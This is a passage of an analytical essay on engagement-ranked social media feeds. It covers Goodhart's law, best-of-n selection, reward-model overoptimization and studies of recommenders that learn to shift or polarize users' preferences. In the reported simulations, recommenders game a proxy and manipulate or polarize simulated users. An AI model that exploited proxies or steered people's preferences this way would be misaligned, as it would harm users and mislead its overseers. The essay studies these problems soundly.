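In two cases, short-term engagement was a poor guide even to long-term use. When YouTube demoted videos that it classified as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than without the change. Facebook removed some of its penalties for low-quality posts, such as clickbait, for a random group of users. Those users saw about 0.4% more posts after a month, but were less active than other users after two years.

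Other tests ranked posts using what users said about them. Facebook used clicks on the small "X" that hides a post to predict which posts people would dislike, and ranked those posts lower. The score for whether posts were "worth your time" rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory posts fell by 8 to 10%. In another test, ranking political posts partly by predicted "worth your time" answers cut views of misinformation by 12% in 15 days.

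People's satisfaction with a platform as a whole is much harder to change. Facebook's switch to "meaningful social interactions" in 2018 increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by only 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no effect on their general well-being. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months.

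### How people feel after leaving

In the 2020 election experiment, people who left Facebook reported slightly better moods, though taking a platform away should make its users worse off if they spend time on it because they value it.

Meta appears to have found something similar in a study it did not publish. *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (Insurance Journal, 2025), a Reuters report, describes filings by American school districts that are suing Meta and other companies. According to internal documents quoted in the filings, people who stopped using Facebook for a week in "Project Mercury", a 2020 study by Meta and the survey firm Nielsen, reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The school districts allege that Meta then ended the project and dismissed the results as tainted by negative media coverage, although some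 of its staff considered them valid.

Meta disputes this account. Fast Company reports that Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the company was disappointed because the study had failed to overcome "expectation effects". People who have often heard that social media is bad for them may report feeling better because they know they have quit. This is a serious problem for any such experiment, since participants always know whether they have left Facebook. The reports on the filings do not give the size of the effect, so it can't be compared with the one in the published experiment.

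These results are also only indirect evidence about ranking, because leaving a platform removes friends' messages, groups and news along with the ranked feed. And people may value something that does not improve their mood.

### Can surveys reveal what people want?

Economists usually trust what people do more than what they say, partly because people can give survey answers that make them look good. The review *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* reports that most Americans, when asked in general terms, say they want to see more accurate, nuanced, friendly and educational posts. It suggests asking such questions in advance, so that the answers do not reflect mindless scrolling. But the more abstract the question, the easier it is to give a respectable answer that has little to do with what one would enjoy. Asking what someone would "ideally" read, as in Khambatta's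 experiment, has the same weakness.

Participants' wish to look good is a less convincing explanation for the Twitter results. Milli's participants judged real tweets from their own feeds, and the feed built from their answers contained about as many attacks on the other side as the engagement feed did. People trying to look tolerant would have rejected those tweets.

The wording of survey questions still matters. Platform staff told Cunningham and colleagues that users often answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from "Do you think this post would make people angry?" Young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) also considered what other people should see and the balance of the whole feed. Someone might therefore want one or two political posts but not a fifth, and a survey that asks about each post separately would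 miss this.

The objection is stronger against Epstein's study, since people's values are not the same as their tastes in posts. Someone who cares deeply about nature may use X only for football. Still, the accounts people followed and the posts they liked did reflect their values, so values have some bearing on what people choose to see. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) avoids part of the problem by letting users choose the values they wanted in their feeds. The order of posts in the resulting feeds was unrelated to their order in the engagement feed. This result is milder than the negative correlation Epstein's team found, and probably closer to what users would notice.

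Dissatisfied users are free to change their settings, but few people change any setting, so sticking with a ranked feed is weak evidence of preferring it. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, only 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to choose to do so, while 35% left the numbers hidden when that was the default.

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys in ranking, but one reported that its predictions of users' survey answers typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real answers. Such a weak signal can correct engagement ranking only a little. Any correction it does make means that audits of existing feeds understate how far ranking purely for engagement would depart from what people say they want.

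### How large the gap is

People wanted the tweets in Twitter's ranked feed slightly more than those in the chronological feed, so the ranked feed as a whole did not fail its users by the standard of Laidlaw and colleagues, who count a proxy as failing only if optimizing it does worse than the baseline. It did fail for political tweets, though by no more than the equivalent of 9 in 100 answers changing from "yes" to "no". On X in 2024, the mismatch between the feed and people's values was weak overall and clear only among Democrats. Nearly all of this evidence comes from one platform in one country, and Facebook's or TikTok's feeds could be better or worse.

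Evidence from other platforms also suggests that the gap is concentrated in certain kinds of post. Staff at the workshop said that the conflict between engagement and quality was greatest over politics and health, and was especially strong for reshares. An internal Facebook analysis found that the 1 to 2% of posts with the widest reach were more likely than average to be ones that users called "bad for the world". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

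In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. Two other platforms at the workshop said they also ranked political and health posts differently from other posts.

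## Would weak optimization be expected to do little harm?

In most experiments, changing a feed has had only small effects on hostility between parties, and Twitter's users wanted the posts in their ranked feeds about as much as those in a chronological one. Someone who still sees engagement ranking as a case of Goodhart's law can reply that feeds optimize too weakly to do much damage. A recommender only picks from posts that people have already written, whereas a system free to pursue engagement by any means might do far more harm. Manheim and Garrabrant make the general point behind this reply, that Goodhart effects matter more when the proxy is optimized more strongly. How much more they matter depends on how the proxy fails.

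### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of the law.

- In the regressional variant, choosing the items with the highest proxy scores also means choosing items whose scores are too high by luck, so the target turns out lower than the scores suggest.
- In the extremal variant, very high scores occur only in unusual conditions, where the ordinary relationship between proxy and target no longer holds.
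- In the causal variant, someone acts to raise the proxy and in doing so breaks or bypasses the connection that made it track the target.
- In the adversarial variant, other people with goals of their own find out which proxy is in use and exploit it.

A feed could fail in all of these ways. A post may rank first because the software overestimated its appeal. A few replies may indicate interest, while thousands indicate a quarrel. Autoplay can raise watch time without making any video better, and page owners can write posts to provoke comments.

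Only the regressional variant is unavoidable, because selecting on any inexact proxy also selects for its error. A simple calculation shows that this variant is also the mildest.

### Picking the best of n posts

Suppose posts' engagement scores and their value to a user both follow bell curves, with a correlation of *r* between them. A post that scores 2 standard deviations above average will, on average, be 2*r* standard deviations above average in value. If a recommender picks the highest-scoring of *n* posts, the pick's value to the user will on average be *r* times the expected highest score, with both measured in standard deviations above average.

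| Posts to choose from | Expected highest score (SD) | Value to the user if *r* = 0.5 (SD) | Side effect if *r* = 0.1 (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.43 | 0.49 |

The highest score among *n* posts grows slowly as *n* increases. Its expected value never exceeds the square root of 2 ln *n*, a classical result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to analyse this kind of selection. Increasing the number of posts from 100 to a million less than doubles the expected highest score.

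The value to the user also keeps rising, although the proxy is far from perfect. The gap between score and value grows too, from 0.77 standard deviations with 10 posts to 1.62 with 1,000. The growth claim is therefore true here in the sense that stronger optimization widens the gap, but users still get better posts at every step. Harm requires something more, such as a negative correlation between score and value. If people tend to want a post less the more engagement it draws, as seems to have been the case for political tweets, even weak selection makes the feed worse.

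The last column shows the effect on a trait the proxy was never meant to measure, such as a post's hostility toward the other party. If hostility has a correlation of 0.1 with the proxy, picking the highest-scoring of 100 posts raises hostility by a quarter of a standard deviation. This is a change in what people see, and their attitudes may change by a different amount. If a feed that was 1 standard deviation more hostile raised people's own hostility by 0.2 standard deviations (an invented figure), the effect would be 0.05 standard deviations, or just under 2 points on the thermometer gap, which would be hard to detect.

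Picking the best of 100 is a reasonable approximation of a real feed. If X picked a user's 35 posts from 2,000 candidates, those posts would score about 2.5 standard deviations above average, almost the same as the best of 100.

### Measuring how hard a process selects

To compare selection with other kinds of optimization, researchers measure how much it changes the odds of each item appearing. With 10 posts to choose from, one near the very top of the range becomes almost ten times as likely to appear as under random choice, and a median post only about a fiftieth as likely. The strength of selection is the average natural logarithm of this factor, taken over the posts that win. Statisticians know this quantity as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the best of *n*, it works out as

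strength = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

which gives 1.4 for 10 posts, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound and not always exact. If all the candidates were identical, for example, choosing among them would change nothing, however many there were.

### A curve that rises and then falls

In the bell-curve model, a positive correlation means that more selection always helps. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that more selection did not always help when they selected answers from language models. Companies often train chatbots with a reward model, software that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. Its score is a proxy for human judgment.

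Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of the human judges. Its score was the target. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of its verdicts, had a language model write many answers to each request, and picked the answer that a smaller model scored highest. As *n* grew, the target score first rose and then fell. It closely followed the curve

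target = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

where *d* is the square root of the selection strength. The researchers settled on this formula using data for *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for *n* up to 60,000.

The constant *a* describes how fast the target improves at first, and *b* describes how quickly the proxy diverges from the target. The target peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to its starting value at *d* = *a*/*b*. The table uses invented values of 1 for *a* and 0.25 for *b*.

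| Answers to choose from | Selection strength | *d* | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

With these constants, the peak comes at about 150 answers and the whole gain disappears at 24 million. With a worse proxy (*b* = 0.5), the peak comes at about 6 answers and the gain is gone by 150. Whether selection is weak or strong therefore depends on the quality of the proxy. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more training data both reduced the damage.

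The curve also makes a single measurement hard to interpret. If people want a feed only slightly more than a chronological one, it could be near the start of the curve, where optimization has so far done little good, or well past the peak, where too much optimization has destroyed most of the benefit. Researchers would need to measure the same feed at several strengths of optimization to tell which.

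Gao interprets *a* as reflecting the regressional variant and *b* as mainly reflecting the extremal one, because the highest-scoring answers become less and less like those the reward model learned from. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep scoring them higher long after extra length has stopped helping. The researchers did not expect their experiment to capture the adversarial variant, since their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose, so they advised caution in extrapolating the curve.

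### When the turn comes

Later work has confirmed that the target often rises and then falls, and has begun to explain when the fall begins. Gao and colleagues fitted a slightly different curve, *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*), to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a high score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that this curve also fits training methods that have no separate reward model.

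Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. They found that the gain grows roughly as the square root of the selection strength until that strength reaches about the logarithm of the number of comparisons in the data. Stronger selection than that brings no further gain and risks a loss. Their formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. It also implies that, once data are the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

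Platforms have far more data than that, but most of it records clicks and watch time. This data helps them predict engagement more accurately, but it doesn't make engagement a better guide to what people value. Survey answers are closer to Aouad's comparisons, and platforms collect far fewer of those.

A proxy can also turn harmful when every score follows a bell curve. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider answers that are either right or wrong. If right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more, selection helps at first and then does harm, because the most extreme scores increasingly belong to wrong answers. The two groups' highest scores draw level at about

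*n* = exp[(difference in means)² ÷ (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

The same reasoning could apply to posts that people value and posts that they regret. Suppose valued posts have an average score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while regretted posts have an average of 0. If the regretted posts' standard deviation is 1.25, the crossover comes at about 3,000 posts, so a feed choosing among a few hundred would be safe. If it is 1.5, the crossover comes at 7 posts. Ragebait plausibly has unusually variable scores, since most provocations get little response and a few set off enormous arguments, but whether a feed's selection counts as weak can depend on a modest difference in spread.

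### When errors can be enormous

The bell curve also assumes that huge errors are extremely rare, but they are more common in heavy-tailed distributions. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats a proxy score as the sum of an item's true value and an error. If the error is independent of the value and has light tails, like a bell curve, a very high score usually means that both are high, so stronger selection keeps finding better items. If the error instead has heavy tails, a very high score usually means a huge error on an item of ordinary value. As selection gets stronger, the average value of the chosen items then approaches that of items picked at random.

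Selection is then useless but not harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that whether selection is useless or harmful also depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, and that long tails make harm more likely.

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed on text written by a language model. A feed's score has some protection too, because it is a weighted sum of probabilities and so has a maximum. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded score prevents the worst outcome. But the maximum can be far above an ordinary post's score. In the example with X's August weights, ordinary posts scored between 0.1 and 0.3, while a reply predicted with certainty would add 5 points. A bad prediction about a heavily weighted action could still outweigh everything else in the score.

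Picking the highest-scoring answer from a fixed number of candidates limits the problem further. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected score of the best of *n* candidates can grow no faster than a power of ln *n*, even with heavy tails. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 doubles ln *n*, which raises the limit by a factor of 1.4 for a bell curve and by a factor of 4 for one of the heavy-tailed distributions the paper covers. A system that can freely change how often it produces each answer has no such limit, because it can reach an arbitrarily high average score by producing a few answers with extremely high scores slightly more often. But the bound applies only to the proxy score and doesn't guarantee that the target improves.

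### Is a feed a weak optimizer?

Several features of feeds limit how hard they can optimize. The clearest is that a Facebook user's friends and followed pages write only so many posts a day, and the recommender cannot show anything more engaging than the best of them. Most of those posts come from people who want to amuse or inform someone rather than score highly. Recommenders also predict individual users' behaviour badly, so the top-ranked post is often not the most engaging one available.

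A feed that scores each post separately also has a short horizon. It cannot show someone a dull post today in order to build a habit that increases engagement next month. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its starting point. Gao and colleagues observe that picking the best of *n* outputs searches close to what the original model would have written, whereas each step of reinforcement learning builds on the one before. Finally, platforms' safeguards hold back some engaging posts.

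However, the final ranking is only one stage of selection. YouTube, TikTok and X can draw on strangers' posts, so they select from millions of items, not just the few thousand that reach that stage. In the bell-curve model, a pool of a million gives a top score of 4.86 standard deviations, which is about twice the figure for a pool of 100, even though the pool is 10,000 times larger.

Platforms also select among ranking formulas by testing new versions on some of their users and keeping the ones that improve their metrics. If arguments raise engagement, this process can lead to formulas that promote them, even if nobody at the company has thought of the connection. Versions of a formula usually differ much less than posts do, so each test probably adds little, but the gains accumulate over years.

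Creators also select posts before the recommender does. If 100 creators each draft ten versions of a post and publish the one they expect to draw the most engagement, a recommender that picks the best of the 100 is effectively picking the best of 1,000. The selection would be stronger if creators used software to generate and test hundreds of versions. Over time, creators also learn what works and write differently, which raises scores across the whole pool. The formulas for picking from a fixed pool don't account for this, which is the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law.

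A short horizon does not guarantee much protection either. In Besbes and colleagues' model of popular and niche items, a platform that valued only the present lost 10.6% of its engagement by trying both kinds, while users' benefit rose by 29%. When the platform looked far ahead, the loss fell to 0.011% and users' benefit rose by 54%. Maximizing engagement therefore left users well short of what they could have had at every horizon, even though the platform was choosing between only two kinds of item. Users still gained from the popular items, so the shortfall was a missed benefit rather than a harm, but it did not require strong optimization.

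Calling this optimization "weak" is only partly accurate. A modern feed selects posts about as strongly as in the middle rows of the tables above, and creators and testing add further optimization. The feed is limited mainly by having to work with posts that other people wrote.

### Facebook's change of weights in 2018

A platform can also change what it selects for without selecting any less strongly. Facebook did so in January 2018, when its "meaningful social interactions" score gave less weight to passive behaviour such as clicks and more to active behaviour such as reshares and reactions. Adam Mosseri, who then ran the news feed, said that news people shared and discussed would reach more users and news they only read would reach fewer.

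Germano and colleagues use this change to test their mathematical model of ranking. In the model, people with more extreme views are more likely to like or share what they agree with, so giving extra weight to likes and shares gives them more influence over what everyone sees. This raises both engagement and polarization. But on subjects where moderate people share as readily as extreme ones, as may be the case with restaurant reviews, the same weight can help good information rank higher.

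The researchers looked for the predicted effect in Italian and American surveys. They measured how much one group changed after January 2018 and subtracted the change in a comparison group that should have been less affected.

| | Italy, political extremism | Italy, affective polarization | United States, political extremism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main group | People who used the internet to form political opinions | Same | Facebook users |
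| Comparison group | People who did not | Same | Users of other social media |
| Survey responses | 26,558 | 14,837 | 11,234 |
| Extra rise after the change | 4.6 percentage points, from 36% | 0.067 on a scale with an SD of 0.57 | 7.2 percentage points, from 19% |
| 95% interval | 1.3 to 7.9 points | 0.01 to 0.13 | 0.6 to 13.9 points |
| Rise in standard deviations | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

"Extremism" here means placing oneself outside the moderate categories on a left–right scale in Italy, or calling oneself "very liberal" or "very conservative" in the United States. The article's text reports a rise in Italian affective polarization of about 0.9 standard deviations, but the figures in its table give 0.12. Even the smaller figure is about four times the estimated effect of leaving Facebook or Instagram for five weeks in 2020.

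Germano and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference from the 2020 experiments. One is that Facebook changed the ranking for everyone, so friends, publishers and politicians could react to it. The other is that the effect took time. Extremism in Italy rose clearly only from the third month after the change, and none of the feed experiments lasted longer than three months.

But this evidence is weaker than a randomized experiment because nobody assigned people to use the internet or Facebook. Anything else that affected the two groups differently in 2018 would distort the estimates. Italy held a general election that March, and people could have experienced the campaign very differently online. The estimates did not shrink when the researchers left out January to March, but the election's consequences continued after that. The Italian survey did not ask about Facebook, so the researchers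 used getting political information online as a substitute. In the United States, the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data broke in March 2018. If moderate people left the platform because of it, the remaining users would look more extreme even if nobody had changed their mind. The American surveys were also too irregular to show convincingly that the two groups had been moving in parallel beforehand.

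If the estimates are roughly right, they are evidence that weak optimization doesn't fully explain small effects. The 2018 change altered what Facebook's recommender selected for, but not how many posts it chose from. In the bell-curve model, the change raised the correlation between score and side effect while the expected highest score stayed the same. The recommender would then have done more harm because its proxy was worse, even though it optimized no more strongly.

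### An explanation that fits too many results

Another problem with the weak-optimization defence is that it lets Goodhart's law fit either result. If the experiments had found that feeds greatly increased hostility, people would have cited them as proof of the law. The experiments found small effects, which defenders attribute to weak optimization. The small effects therefore give the law little support.

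The defence could still be true. The null results are evidence against the claim that feeds already do great harm, so they give some support to everyone who denies it. But they don't favour weak optimization over other explanations for small harm. Engagement might be a nearly harmless proxy because it is barely related to hostility. Or feeds might show people much more hostility without changing their attitudes, which are hard to shift.

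In the bell-curve model, the effect on attitudes is the product of three numbers: how far the chosen posts' scores exceed the average, how strongly score correlates with hostility, and how much attitudes respond to a more hostile feed. An experiment that measures only attitudes gives only the product. The invented figures below show three ways to get the same result, with all effects in standard deviations.

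| Explanation | Selection | Correlation | Response | Effect now | Effect if the feed picked the best of a million | Effect of a feed 1 SD more hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak optimization | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.025 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Nearly harmless proxy | 2.5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Attitudes hard to move | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The last two columns show how to tell the three explanations apart. If weak selection is limiting the effect, much stronger selection should increase the effect about tenfold. Under the other two explanations, the effect should only double. Adding hostile posts directly to feeds can distinguish those two, because it bypasses the ranking. The added posts should have a clear effect if the proxy is nearly harmless, but very little if attitudes are hard to move.

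Existing studies provide rough values for some of these numbers. Twitter's ranked feed made political tweets about a quarter of a standard deviation more hostile than a chronological feed did. If it selected about as strongly as picking the best of 100 posts, that implies a correlation of about 0.1 between hostility and ranking score. Adding hostile posts to people's feeds on X made them colder toward the other party, so attitudes can change. An attitude response of 0.1 would then produce an effect of about 0.025 (2.5 × 0.1 × 0.1), close to the estimates for leaving Facebook or Instagram. This estimate combines studies of different platforms, so it is only a plausibility check. It suggests that effects are small mainly because hostile posts have only a slight advantage in the ranking and attitudes respond only slightly to them, and less because feeds select weakly.

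A dose-response experiment could test this. Researchers could build a feed without safeguards, as William Brady's team did on Bluesky, and randomly assign people to versions that pick each post from 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 candidates. They would measure how much people want the posts, how hostile the posts are and how people feel about the other party. If only the regressional variant applied, people's ratings of how much they want the posts would rise in proportion to the expected highest scores of 0, 1.54, 2.51 and 3.24. If Gao's curve applied, the ratings would peak and then fall. If engagement were negatively correlated with what people want, the ratings would fall from the start. Giving other groups different weights but the same number of candidates would test the proxy separately from the strength of selection.

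Such an experiment would need far more people for some outcomes than for others. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in how hostile or welcome the posts are takes about 400 people per group. Detecting a difference of 0.03 in affective polarization takes about 17,000, or perhaps 6,000 if the researchers adjust for people's earlier answers. The experiment would also miss creators' reactions unless whole communities received the same version.

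Even a smooth curve could mislead outside the range tested. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems with AI agents, warns that the extremal variant of Goodhart's law involves a sharp change in behaviour as a system scales up, often with little or no warning. A defender of the weak-optimization argument could therefore always say that the danger starts just beyond the strongest feed tested so far. To make the argument refutable, they would have to say in advance how much harm a given amount of selection should produce.

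Changes that platforms have made offer some tests of such predictions. Facebook sharply cut the weight on reshares in 2020, so if the 2018 weights increased extremism, extremism should have grown more slowly among Facebook users afterward. Instagram's move toward a more heavily algorithmic feed in 2021 tests the effect of selection itself. If the harm had been small because selection was weak, the gap between what Instagram showed people and what they wanted should have widened after the change.

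## Do feeds change users to make them easier to predict?

The models of selection above treat users' tastes as fixed and predict only which posts win. In Russell's more alarming account, the recommender gets more clicks by making its users more predictable. In 2021 the economist Zach Freitas-Groff asked whether anyone had evidence of this. He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do it, but doubted that existing ones did. He argued that making a person more predictable is hard, so any gain would be very small compared with the noise and with the much easier gain from showing people what they already like to click.

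Freitas-Groff also distinguished changing what people want from showing them what exists. If a feed introduces someone to a YouTube channel and they then watch its other videos, their tastes may not have changed. He added that being wrong would be quite scary, because it would mean people are much more vulnerable to current algorithms than he had thought.

An invented example shows how noise could hide the gain. Suppose users click on 1% of posts. A well-matched post has a 2% chance of a click, so it adds 0.01 clicks on average. A steering post has only the usual 1% chance, but it raises the chance of a click on each of the next 1,000 posts from 1% to 1.001%, which also adds 0.01 clicks on average. By the usual sample-size formula, a platform would need to show well-matched and average posts about 2,300 times each to detect the first gain reliably. To detect the second, it would need to show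 steering and average posts to more than 1.5 million users each, because the total number of clicks on 1,000 later posts varies so much by chance.

The largest platforms have enough users for that, so noise alone would not stop them. But their software would first find the easy gains from better matching, and would find the delayed ones only if its training rewarded them.

### Why the time horizon matters

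A recommender that predicts the next click gets no such credit. Reinforcement learning can instead train a system to maximize a sum of present and future rewards:

value = reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the reward after that + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future clicks count. Suppose that post A has a 5% chance of a click and leaves the user unchanged, while post B has a 3% chance but adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a click on every later post. With γ at 0, the system picks A. Choosing B gives up 2 percentage points now, and the later gains add up to 0.1 × γ/(1 − γ) points after discounting, so the system picks B once γ exceeds about 0.95. It only has to learn that more clicks tend to follow posts like B, which doesn't require any concept of a user's mind.

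A feed can have an incentive to steer its users without actually steering them. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve a system's score, "revealed" if training would lead the system to learn that behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and "pursued" if the system actually behaves that way. Russell claims that feeds pursue the incentive.

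### What recommenders learn from simulated users

Krueger's team showed that a short horizon does not always keep the incentive hidden. They tested this with a game in which cooperating loses a learner half a point now but gains it a point in the next round. A learner trained to maximize only its current-round score should never cooperate, and ordinary learners almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and repeatedly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many learners now cooperated, because those that had cooperated earlier had higher scores when the copying took place.

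Platforms test new ranking formulas in a similar way, so a formula that raised engagement by changing users would have an advantage. The selection is probably much weaker than in the simulation, which copied whole models every few steps, but building a feed from next-click predictors doesn't rule out the incentive to change users.

The same researchers built a toy news recommender. By design, showing an article increased a user's interest in similar ones, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained this way had changed their audience more than equally accurate ones trained normally. Part of this change came from some kinds of users leaving, which makes an audience easier to predict without changing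 anyone's interests.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users whose tastes drifted toward whatever would make the recommendations they expected more enjoyable. The researchers made users with certain tastes choose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users toward those tastes. They compared a one-step recommender with one trained by reinforcement learning on total engagement. They also scored the chosen items by users' original tastes and by the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

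| Recommender | Engagement | Score by original tastes | Score by tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the one-step recommender, from items that users would originally have valued at about zero. The one-step recommender pushed users toward the same tastes, but less strongly. A feed can therefore shift people's tastes in a consistent direction without planning ahead.

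*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes the simulation closest to Russell's story. The recommender makes 30 recommendations to one of five simulated users, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Whenever partisans see an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on their own side's articles. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on experiments in which exposure to opposing views increased polarization.

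The recommender learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side the user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed articles from the opposing side, although few got clicks. In the second half it got more clicks because the user had become more loyal to their own side. It used the same strategy on users who were not in its training. It recommended centrist articles to the centrist, whom it could not polarize.

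But a much simpler recommender got about as many clicks. It chose sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then stuck with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because their system kept learning to polarize people when a safer strategy would have got about as many clicks. The result also fits Freitas-Groff's argument, since deliberate steering gained little over plain matching even in a simulation designed to reward it. The comparison isn't clean, though, because about a third of the simpler recommender's random choices would have come from the opposing side, so it polarized users a little by accident.

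Recommenders can also raise clicks without matching users' tastes better or changing them. In simulations from *Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022), users scored every item before seeing any recommendations. Algorithms that accounted for how items look side by side got more clicks, but a smaller share of those clicks went to items the users had originally favoured. One method was to show an item alongside similar but worse ones, which made it look better.

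These studies show what a recommender could learn in a model of users, not what deployed feeds have learned. Krueger's, Carroll's and Kasirzadeh's teams all decided how recommendations would change their simulated users, and Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive. Russell co-wrote that paper, which appeared three years after his book and says that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured".

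### Reinforcement learning in real products

Facebook was already using reinforcement learning on its users before Russell's book came out. According to *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018), the company had used a score like the one that ranks posts to decide which push notifications to send. For some types of notification, it replaced this score with a system that estimates the long-term value of sending a notification and of dropping it. The system is rewarded when people are active on Facebook and penalized slightly for each notification it sends. Facebook retrained it daily and reported a significant improvement in activity and "meaningful interactions".

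A system like this could be rewarded for changing its users, for instance by building a habit of checking the app. But it decided whether to interrupt people and had no control over which political posts they saw. Gauci and colleagues measured how much people used Facebook, but not whether their tastes changed. They also don't compare the system with a similar one that looks only one step ahead, so the improvement may not have come from looking further ahead.

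YouTube has used reinforcement learning to choose recommendations. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a three-week test in which a model trained on long-term value produced sessions with more engagement than the production model, which optimized immediate engagement. That year Minmin Chen, a researcher at Google Brain, said of another YouTube algorithm, Reinforce, "We can really lead the users towards a different state". In *How YouTube's algorithms to keep us watching are helping to radicalise viewers* (2019), Ditum compares such remarks to a super-villain's.

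Chen's remark is good evidence that YouTube's engineers wanted to change what people watched. It is weaker evidence for Russell's claim, because the algorithm was meant to widen users' tastes, and someone with wider tastes may well be harder to predict. "State" is a technical term in reinforcement learning for the situation a system is in, so the phrase may have sounded less sinister to the conference audience.

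Longer horizons have since become common enough for companies to test them at scale. *RecoMind* (2025) describes a test with 40 million users of a video platform, which compared reinforcement learning with a recommender that looked one step ahead. People with the long-horizon version watched 8.85% more videos, and the number of videos they watched for at least ten seconds rose by 15.81%. This is the most relevant comparison because it shows that looking ahead can increase viewing in a real product. But the system was trained to look ahead only within a session. It could have increased viewing without changing people's tastes, by varying the videos so that people didn't get bored or by learning their tastes sooner.

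*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system that Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, trained to value the long-run relationship between a viewer and a creator. In late 2024 the company used it for 20% of its short-video app's users. Watch time rose by 0.131%, which is less than five extra seconds a day for someone who watches an hour a day, and the share of people returning each week rose by 0.021%. The company considers these increases highly significant at its scale.

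The Kuaishou test weakens the part of Freitas-Groff's objection about noise, since a platform can evidently measure very small delayed gains. It does not weaken his other point, that matching existing tastes is the easier way to gain. Predicting behavior even a day ahead is still difficult. *SaFRO* (2026), another Kuaishou project, had to use a simulator to estimate whether people would return the next day, because its offline data could not show how they would have responded to different recommendations.

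*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) looked for signs of steering in Amazon's recommender, using book ratings from 1998 to 2018. It calculated a "Barrier-to-Exit", roughly how much rating activity it takes for someone to go from unusually high to unusually low interest in a category. The barrier rose by about 1.8% a year, or 43% over two decades, so on this measure it became harder for people to show Amazon that their tastes had changed.

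The result covers only about 50,000 very active reviewers out of roughly 15 million, and Amazon probably learns more from browsing and purchases than from ratings. The study also has no comparison group, so the trend could reflect changes in who reviews books or how they review them. Rystrøm says the result is no "smoking gun".

### Telling steering from ordinary influence

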